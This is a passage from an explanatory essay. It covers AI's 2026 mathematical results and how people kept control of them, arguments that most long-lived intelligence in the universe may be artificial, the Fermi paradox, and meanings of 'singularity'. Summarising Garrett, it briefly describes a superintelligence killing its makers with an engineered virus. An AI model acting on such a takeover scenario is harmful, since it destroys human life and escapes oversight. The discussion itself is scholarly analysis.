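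However, artificial intelligence could succeed biological intelligence without being better at everything. Squirrels' memory for acorns has given them no power over people, and people came to dominate the Earth despite being weaker than gorillas. Machines would need to lead only in the abilities that matter for research and power, such as inventing technology, planning, persuading people and winning conflicts, and these abilities could be spread over many machines. Kelly's own industrial example supports this, since engines and cranes took over most heavy work although none of them had all-round physical ability.

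Kelly's prediction that trade-offs would prevent a general-purpose mind from outperforming specialised ones has not held up well either. The AI behind the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a version of Claude, a general-purpose language model that people also use to write software and draft letters. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong, and part of his objection survives. If abilities are separate, machines will overtake people in some of them years before others, and there may be no single date on which they become "smarter".

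### Mathematics from September to November 2026

Mathematical research is one of the abilities that matter, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. The problem asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can ever break down. OpenAI's AI proved that they can, giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

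In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls that a week earlier he had promised to write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium problem, and had agreed that this might take a while. Credit for the result is disputed. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that Tristan Buckmaster had announced progress with Levent Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that the equations can break down without any outside force.

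On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's count in *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Computers can quickly find fairly good answers to many such problems. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that finding even slightly better answers than a standard method gives is often NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

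Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the paper's proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction, and she thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. Three other researchers had heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone before it appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

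Later in October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis stated that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI's AI found one that, apart from smaller factors, needs about

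2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

An internal Claude model had found an algorithm of this kind on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The model produced 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) and had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

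The refutation is also an example of capability that brings almost no practical power. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a problem that large.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. In its simplest version, it concerns how many prime numbers there are up to n. We can estimate this number by treating each whole number x as having an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by no more than roughly the square root of n.

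The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers had also used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs to check the reasoning. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians, who work only at "biological speeds", will need years to reconstruct the ideas behind it.

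Progress was fast even by the standards of that year. In August a Claude model had tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt led to another new result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. Mathematicians working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI soon reported problems in it, and mathematicians were still working through it several days later.

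Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI showed that the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows like n^2.25, and that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had expected any proof of a limit above n² to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

These results show that AI is not limited to the human level in mathematics, since it has proved things that no person had managed to prove, sometimes with no human help. But mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can fail thousands of times with little lost and without waiting for physical experiments. Williams raises the possibility that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not be as capable far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and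 might struggle to plan a wedding.

### Where people still lead

Even in mathematics, AI fails more often than it succeeds. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. Nobody had solved the rest either, so this figure does not show that people are better at solving them. People were clearly better at explaining the results. Within days of the 3-SAT announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and a post on Fortnow's blog recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the idea.

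People are also still better than machines at controlling a body in unfamiliar surroundings. Robots do well at repeated jobs in places that engineers have prepared for them, but a person can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make tea. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that the skills people find effortless are the hardest to build because natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. His explanation fits 2026 well, as machines prove theorems that almost nobody can follow but still have trouble with housework.

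A machine that lacked the physical control to repair a power line would depend on people who could, much as Butler's machines depended on their human keepers. But it could still design the line and direct the repairs. Being needed for physical work protects people less than being needed for their judgement.

### Doing the work and making the decisions

A machine can surpass people at a task without replacing them as decision-makers. Chess programs have been able to beat world champions since 1997, but people still run the tournaments and write the rules. People also kept control of AI's mathematical work in 2026. People at OpenAI gave the AI its problems and released the October results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

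Human guidance varied widely. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to press reports collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge also discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership. Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm without human input, but Anthropic's researchers worked on the presentation and the company published the result.

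Machines can also replace people who would do the job better. Rees admits that the Curiosity rover on Mars may miss discoveries that no human geologist would overlook, but he sees little practical reason to send people into space because robots are much cheaper. The rover does the geologist's fieldwork, and scientists on Earth decide what it should investigate.

People keep the final decision only as long as they can overrule a machine and can tell when they should. In mathematics, they are starting to rely on trust. Aaronson now assumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. That is reasonable when independent programs such as Lean can check every line. A government that trusted an AI's advice on war or taxation in the same way would have no equivalent check to show when the advice was wrong.

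## Whether most long-lived intelligence would be artificial

If civilisations usually build minds more capable than their own within a few thousand years of inventing the computer, and some of them then last for hundreds of millions of years, nearly all the intelligence in the universe would be artificial, because the biological stage would be comparatively short. Steven Dick made the fullest case for this in 2003, and several astronomers and philosophers have offered shorter versions.

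### Dick's three premises

Dick argues that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that technological civilisations last at least a century and probably much longer, and that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution in the long run.

Dick assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about a billion years of the Big Bang, 13.7 billion years ago, and that some of them had rocky planets. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, it could have appeared somewhere 7.5 billion years ago. Other estimates he cites range from 1.7 to 8 billion years, though the lowest is the age of a typical civilisation rather than the oldest one. The argument depends only on the ages being very large, so an error of a billion years would not weaken it.

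The lifetime of a technological civilisation, L, is much harder to estimate. It is the last term in the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many such civilisations the galaxy contains. The equation multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by the number of habitable planets per star, by the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, and finally by L. The only evidence about L is that humans have had radio for a little over a century. Dick thinks some part of civilisation would survive even a nuclear war. Comets or asteroids large enough to bring down a civilisation strike about every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions occur every few tens of millions of years. He therefore puts L between 100 years and tens of millions of years, or up to billions for a civilisation that learns to prevent such disasters or moves part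 of itself into space.

Dick bases the third premise on what he calls the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, cultures change mainly through efforts to preserve and increase knowledge and intelligence, and people will increase intelligence wherever they can. His reason is that societies with more knowledge gain an advantage over their rivals, just as *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other human species. Dick thinks the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering could add, so he expects most of the improvement to come from AI.

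This is the weakest of his premises. Without an accepted theory of cultural evolution, the principle is only an extrapolation from human history. Competition may make rival states feel forced to build the cleverest machines they can, but a planet with one government would not be under that pressure. A society could also build machines that enormously increase its total intelligence and still keep the important decisions for itself.

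Dick sorts civilisations into stages according to how long they have had computers and radio, which arrived at almost the same time on Earth.

| Lifetime of the civilisation | Stage | Prospects for a radio search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Contact possible, but civilisations scarce |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Mixture of biology and machine | A mixture of techniques needed |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct contact unlikely |

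He then compares a biological stage of about a thousand years with a lifetime of a billion years, and concludes that "only one in a million civilizations are biological." That figure requires civilisations to last far longer than the table does. A civilisation that lasted 10,000 years would reach the last stage but would have been biological for a tenth of its life.

### Civilisations that never cross over

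Dick's estimate also assumes that every civilisation becomes artificial unless it dies out first. Some might survive and remain biological, and a simple formula shows how much they would affect the estimate.

Let p be the share of civilisations that cross over to artificial intelligence. Every civilisation is biological for T_b years before the point at which some of them cross. Those that cross last another T_a years, and those that never cross last another T_s years. If civilisations arise at a steady rate, the share of them that are artificial at any given time is

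p·T_a / (T_b + (1 − p)·T_s + p·T_a)

With T_b at 1,000 years and T_a at a billion, the results are as follows.

| Share that cross over (p) | Further life of those that never cross (T_s) | Artificial share |
|---|---|---|
| All | Not applicable | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million years | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 billion years | 50% |

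The top row gives Dick's estimate. The next row shows that if the civilisations that don't cross over die out, crossing over can be very rare and still produce an overwhelming artificial majority. One crossing in a million would be enough for an even split. But if biological civilisations can last as long as artificial ones, the artificial share is roughly p, however quickly the crossing happens. The great age of the universe and the speed of cultural change are therefore not enough to establish Dick's conclusion, which also requires biological civilisations either to cross over or to die young.

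Biological civilisations would not necessarily be short-lived. Machines can survive some disasters that would kill every living thing on a planet, but a civilisation that has lasted a million years has presumably learned to deflect asteroids. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, put the time left for life on Earth at up to 1.3 billion years, so a biological civilisation might last a billion years without leaving its home planet.

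The formula counts civilisations, not minds. If each artificial civilisation contained a thousand times as many minds as a biological one, the artificial share of minds in the 0.1% row would be about half. Dick defines a postbiological universe by the majority of "intelligent life", which could mean a majority of civilisations or of minds.

### Shostak, Schneider and Gale

Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, proposed in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009) that a species develops synthetic intelligence soon after it learns to communicate across space. Astronomers who point their telescopes at habitable planets may therefore be chasing "a very short-lived prey." An essay on the Caltech alumni website puts the gap for humans at less than two centuries from the invention of radio. In The Conversation, Martin Rees similarly calls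 human-level organic intelligence "a brief interlude" before the machines take over.

In The Kurzweil Library's *Astronomer Seeks ET Machines*, Shostak also suggests that the first intelligent machines could keep their lead and dominate the galaxy's intelligence, because they evolve so much faster than living things. If he is right, T_s depends partly on other civilisations, since machines from another star could displace a biological civilisation that had decided against building intelligent machines itself.

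The philosopher Susan Schneider expects the change to take only a few hundred years, judging from the human case. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic is not sharp. A creature that became superintelligent by improving its own neurons would be postbiological, though many people wouldn't call it an AI. Her wording makes the claim easier to defend, because most old intelligence could be engineered even if much of it still ran on living cells.

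In *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) use "Singularity" to mean the point at which computers overtake the human brain, and suggest that older civilisations passed theirs long ago. They think the resulting machines would prefer cold, dry places in space, perhaps the Lagrangian points, where a spacecraft can hold its position relative to two larger bodies using little fuel. They report that a photographic search for alien objects at such points near the Earth, published in 1980, found none.

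Gale and colleagues support their timetable with the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which they compare with the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. That comparison is doubtful because, by their own figures, humans have fewer than half as many neurons as elephants, and bees navigate, communicate and run a hive with about a million.

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extrapolate from the Earth, where the change from biological to artificial intelligence is incomplete. From this one example we can infer that a technological species may start building artificial minds, but not how often such species complete the change or how long the artificial minds last.

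### Minds that may feel nothing

Even if most old minds are artificial, they may not be conscious. Schneider suggests that silicon may be the wrong material, because carbon seems chemically better suited to complex life and might be better suited to experience as well. Schneider also suggests that consciousness might not automatically accompany intelligence, in which case somebody would have to engineer it deliberately. Companies have reasons not to try, since a robot that could suffer would expose them to accusations of slavery and perhaps to a ban.

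Her remaining reason is efficiency. Human beings seem to need conscious attention mainly for new and difficult tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. In Nautilus, Schneider asks what could be new to a superintelligence that had already mastered everything. But no mind masters everything, since mathematics alone has an endless supply of harder problems. A mind that kept improving itself would spend much of its time on things it couldn't yet do. If consciousness helps with new tasks, a superintelligence might need more of it.

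Schneider suggests using brain implants to test whether silicon can support conscious experience. If surgeons replaced a region involved in conscious experience with a silicon chip and the patient lost some kind of experience, that would be evidence against silicon. But the chip might simply be a bad copy of the neurons. A success would also be hard to interpret, because a chip that did exactly the same job as the neurons would lead the patient to give the same reports whether or not the experience was still there.

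Whether artificial intelligences are conscious does not affect the count of intelligent civilisations if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, as it does for Legg and Hutter, but it matters a great deal to whether the outcome is good. Schneider fears that consciousness may be only "a blip" in the history of the universe, which would leave the universe much like the planet of unconscious machines that George Eliot imagined in 1879.

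### Deliberate restraint

A civilisation might foresee its replacement by artificial intelligence and refuse it. Dick concedes that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil may underestimate the moral resistance to replacing the human species, which would make the American dispute over abortion look minor. He mentions the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to protect human nature. Dick replies that such objections may lose their force over time "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself." This reply is circular, because the objection is that a society might choose not to follow the principle.

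A better reply, which doesn't use the principle, is that a ban has to hold every year because a civilisation needs to cross over only once. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a ban would need an annual risk of failure below about one in 1.4 billion. If the annual risk were one in a million, nearly every civilisation that survived would cross over within several million years. The biological stage would then average about a million years instead of a thousand, but with an artificial stage of a billion years, 99.9% of civilisations would still be artificial.

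This reply assumes that the risk stays constant, but it might fall. A world government that had enforced its ban for 10,000 years could have excellent surveillance, no rivals and a population horrified by thinking machines. It might also use simpler machines to watch for clever ones. Nobody knows whether any institution could become that stable, and the oldest human ones are only a few thousand years old. But to defeat Dick's conclusion, restraint has to be permanent in a fair number of civilisations, and even a million-year delay isn't enough.

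### Extinction during the handover

A civilisation might die out while trying to move from biological to artificial intelligence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops almost every civilisation before it can spread through space. AI advances quickly because it depends mostly on computation, while settling other planets is slow and expensive. A civilisation therefore faces the dangers of AI while all its members still live on one planet.

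Garrett expects technological civilisations to last only 100 to 200 years. He uses an optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which the number of civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, and estimates that one or two exist at any time. This fits the failure to find any others, but it only weakly supports his theory, because a smaller chance of life or intelligence arising would explain the failure equally well.

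He describes two ways AI could end a civilisation, with opposite effects on the share of long-lived intelligence that is artificial. In one, rival groups hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict escalates into nuclear war before the machines can survive without people, so biological and artificial intelligence end together. In the other, a superintelligence decides that its makers are a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. A machine capable of that might last for a very long time.

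The filter would also have to be almost perfect to prevent an artificial majority. Suppose civilisations are biological for 200 years and then nearly all destroy themselves. If one in five million produced machines that lasted a billion years, artificial civilisations would be as common as biological ones. A failure rate that close to total is hard to believe, because Garrett's mechanism depends on weapons, politics and the timing of space travel, which would surely vary between planets.

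### A return to biology

The shift from biological to artificial intelligence might not be permanent either. Cirkovic (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, argues that in many scenarios the trend away from biology eventually reverses. Postbiological civilisations would reintegrate with the living universe, in a broad sense of "living", until the products of their culture were indistinguishable from the natural environment. One plausible reason is that a machine that had to repair itself for millions of years with whatever materials were nearby would benefit from working like a cell.

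In the formula, a reversal would shorten T_a. Whether it would also add to the biological total depends on what counts as "biological". The new minds might be made of living tissue, but they would descend from engineered ones and would not be products of natural selection alone. Cirkovic gives a good reason to doubt that silicon machines are the final form of intelligence, but a much weaker reason to expect minds like ours to return.

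A related doubt is whether machines would keep the drive for more intelligence. *Against the Empire*, a 2008 paper on whether advanced civilisations expand, holds that the postbiological transition removes most biological motivations. The paper uses this point against the idea of galactic empires, but the point also casts doubt on the Intelligence Principle. Dick derives the drive for more intelligence from competition for survival, then assumes that machines which no longer face that competition would keep the drive.

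### If intelligence is rare

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life must be extremely rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years, and human beings appeared about halfway through. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about the same time, that would be a strange coincidence, since biology and the lifetimes of stars are not directly connected. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star allows, so on most planets it never does, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late.

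The delay would come from "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With five steps, half of the planets that succeed would do so in the last 13% of the available time. Later estimates suggest that life on Earth will end well before the Sun does, which puts our arrival 70 to 80% of the way through the available time.

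Mills and colleagues question the assumption that the timing of evolution is independent of changes in the planet. Animals need oxygen, which took billions of years to build up sufficiently on Earth, so our late arrival may reflect when the planet became fit for us rather than luck. An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once isn't necessarily improbable either. Later instances may have failed because the first success had taken all the available space, or they may have left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, biologists would probably never have found out.

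Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still presents both models. If Carter is right, there are far fewer civilisations of every kind, but the artificial share stays the same because their rarity cancels out of the formula. The same applies to *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which models a planet's history as four stages, from no life to a "Space Age". A civilisation in the last stage could consist of living beings or machines.

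The rarity of civilisations would matter if ours were the only one. The artificial share of long-lived intelligence would then depend on what happens here, which is still undecided, and there would be no other civilisations to base a prediction on.

### The silent sky

Two observations bear on Dick's conclusion. Nobody from another star seems to be here, although even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age. Mills and colleagues call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They call the lack of any detected signals from elsewhere the Great Silence.

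Machines make the first absence more puzzling, as in Tipler's argument about self-reproducing probes. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Launching it takes at least 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every likely target within 100 light-years. If some of the probes built others, they could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space has ever arisen within reach of us.

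That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Ivliev expects such a civilisation to expand quietly, using small machines that are hard to notice, and nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule out a dormant object the size of a suitcase. The absence of large, obvious machines is stronger evidence, and suggests that civilisations which rebuild whole planetary systems are rare or absent in our part of the galaxy.

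Machines may see no point in expanding. Ivliev reports a proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov that civilisations expand for prestige or romance, and that those which let AI guide their decisions would lose interest. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* also builds on Dick's idea of a postbiological universe to explain why searches for extraterrestrial intelligence have failed, and predicts that evolution will stop being Darwinian. Dick suggests that the Fermi paradox may disappear once "the psychology of biological beings no longer rules." The difficulty is that each explanation has to apply to every civilisation, because a single exception could have filled the galaxy in a few million years.

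Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, explains the lack of signals very differently from how he did before. Civilisations may be common and long-lived, but we can detect them only while they use technology that we recognise. If a technology improves a million-fold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, it doubles about 20 times, so we can detect it for about 20 doubling times. That is 2,000 years if the technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and only 20 if it doubles every year. Garrett concedes that old equipment or deliberate beacons could keep a civilisation detectable for much longer.

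Garrett's two papers give opposite explanations for why we haven't detected other civilisations. In the first, civilisations die out within a couple of centuries, and in the second they may last for ages without our noticing. We can't tell which is right from the lack of detections.

Under his second model, observation might not settle the matter. Slow civilisations stay visible for longest, so astronomers would find them more easily. Rees expects any intelligence we detect to be electronic, but by Garrett's reasoning it might well be a civilisation that had deliberately limited its technology, even in a galaxy full of machines.

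Gale and colleagues suggest that advanced machines communicate by quantum entanglement, a link between particles that we could not overhear. This explanation fails as it stands because entanglement can't carry a message by itself. The results at each end look random until somebody compares them by ordinary means such as radio or light. Machines could still avoid being overheard by using narrow laser beams that miss the Earth.

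The search has also been small. According to the Caltech essay, astronomers have examined only a few thousand star systems over a wide range of frequencies. Even the best experiments could detect a transmitter broadcasting in all directions across the galaxy only if it used about 10,000 times as much power as all of humanity. Mills and colleagues point out that most researchers in the field don't find the silence puzzling.

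Rahvar and Rouhani nevertheless derive a limit from it. They assume the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for five billion years, and let f be the fraction that ever produce a technological civilisation. The expected number of civilisations at any time is then f·L/5,000, where L is their average lifetime in years. If every such planet produces one and we are currently alone, L can't exceed about 5,000 years. They stress that this is a limit under optimistic assumptions, not a forecast. The number of suitable planets could be ten times higher or lower, and civilisations lasting up to about 100,000 years could easily miss one another.

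Their limit applies to the average lifetime of a civilisation, which is the denominator of the share formula. If civilisations lasted a billion years, we could be alone only if fewer than one in 200,000 of these planets produced one. The limit constrains the artificial share much less. If every civilisation became artificial after 1,000 years and died after 5,000, the average lifetime would be within the limit, yet 80% of civilisations would be artificial.

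We have seen no signs of other civilisations, which is slight evidence against the idea that most long-lived intelligence is artificial. Machines travel well, so old machine civilisations would be more likely to have left something for us to see than old biological ones that stayed at home. But we would also see nothing if the galaxy had hardly any old civilisations of either kind.

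## What is meant by a singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled it in *John von Neumann*, a memoir published in 1958, the year after his friend's death. They had discussed the accelerating change in technology and ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form.

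In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often by becoming infinite. Near an essential singularity, the most extreme kind, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, however small the region around the point. Von Neumann probably didn't mean anything so exact. In Ulam's report of the remark, he gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines, although he had helped to design some of the first computers. Later writers defined the word more precisely, but in conflicting ways. Some use it for an event with a date, and others for a trend that has been going on for thousands of years.

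### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

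Good overstated the case when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, and each new machine is only slightly better at finding improvements, the machines would keep getting better, but more and more slowly.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge established "the Singularity" as the name for the arrival of superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to have the means to create such minds within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence, until every existing model of the future was useless. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their galactic empires millions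 of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept to the same dates and wrote that people might create superhuman creatures "or become" them. His 1993 essay had listed computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and better human brains as possible routes. By his definition, a drug that made everyone a genius could bring about the Singularity without a transition from biological to artificial intelligence. Such a transition could also happen without a Singularity, if machines took over the world's decisions across three centuries, too gradually to upset anyone's forecasts.

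### Three schools and nine meanings

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky divided believers in a singularity into three groups, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He wrote the post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded and which studies the risks of advanced AI.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology helps to create more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely |
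| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, so superintelligence arrives very quickly |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. This assumes that superhuman engineers would improve chips no faster than human ones, which contradicts the strong claim about an explosion. It also assumes that we can know what those engineers would build, which contradicts the strong claim about prediction.

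The other two strong claims are easier to reconcile. A chess player who can't predict a much better program's next move can still predict that the program will win. Similarly, we might correctly expect a superintelligence to appear quickly and achieve its goals, without knowing how it would do so or what the world would look like afterwards.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. Only some of them refer to something that could have a date.

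| Meaning | What happens | Could it have a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No, it is a trend |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | No, unless the feedback suddenly strengthens |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems build still smarter ones | Yes, for its start |
| Superintelligence | A mind far better than any human one exists | Yes, if people agree on a test |
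| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | Only for a particular forecaster |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | A period rather than a day |
| Complexity disaster | Growth makes society unstable until a crisis changes the rules | Yes, for the crisis |
| Inflexion point | Progress stops speeding up and begins to slow | Yes, but only in hindsight |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite | Yes, but hardly anyone thinks it could happen |

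People who mean different things by "singularity" can date it a century apart while agreeing on the facts. Sandberg describes an attempt by D. J. LePoire to fit S-shaped curves to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925. If "singularity" means an inflexion point, physics has already had one. The economist Robin Hanson found that the world economy had grown in three main stages, corresponding roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. If the word means a phase transition, there have been several. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) leaves the matter open by describing the singularity as "an event or phase".

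### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has no special point. A quantity x grows exponentially if its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = rx, so x = e^(rt) if x starts at 1

If x grows at 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. An observer looking back over the previous century sees x multiply by the same factor in any year, so no year stands out as the moment when growth takes off.

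Hyperbolic growth does have a special point. Here the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to x:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls at the constant rate k. If x starts at 1, then

1/x = 1 − kt, so x = 1/(1 − kt)

The formula reaches infinity when t = 1/k. With k = 0.02 a year, that happens after 50 years.

| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth at 2% | Current rate of hyperbolic growth |
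|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% a year |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2.5% a year |
| 25 | 2 | 1.65 | 4% a year |
| 45 | 10 | 2.46 | 20% a year |
| 49 | 50 | 2.66 | 100% a year |
| 50 | Infinite | 2.72 | Infinite |

The two curves are almost the same for the first decade. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double, 12.5 to double again, 6.25 to double a third time, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

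Observers at different points on a hyperbolic growth curve all calculate the same date for when it reaches infinity. The time left is 1 divided by the current annual growth rate. An observer in year 0 sees growth of 2% and expects infinity in 50 years, while one in year 25 sees 4% and expects it in 25 years, so both calculate year 50.

More generally, if dx/dt = gx^φ, x reaches infinity in finite time only when φ is greater than 1. If growth starts at 2% a year, x takes 50 years to get there when φ is 2 and 500 years when φ is 1.1. Even slightly increasing returns therefore produce a mathematical singularity, though it may be far away.

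Even smaller differences in the assumptions can decide whether there is a singularity. Sandberg's review includes two variations on a model by Hans Moravec. Growth under dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) is extremely fast but never becomes infinite, while growth under dx/dt = x(1 + (ln x)²) becomes infinite in a finite time. The second has the lower growth rate until x passes about 2.7, so early data could easily suggest the wrong model. Kurzweil preferred the first, partly because he thought infinite information in a finite time was very unlikely.

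Good's feedback loop can also produce a hyperbola. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled a community of human and artificial researchers. In his model, a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster, so a fixed budget buys more artificial researchers. For a large community, growth comes very close to dx/dt = kx². If computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the budget initially adds enough artificial researchers each year to match the original community, the formula reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of the budget, it takes about 17 years longer. The model assumes that more researchers always speed up progress in proportion, which Good's critics dispute.

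### Why real growth leaves the curve

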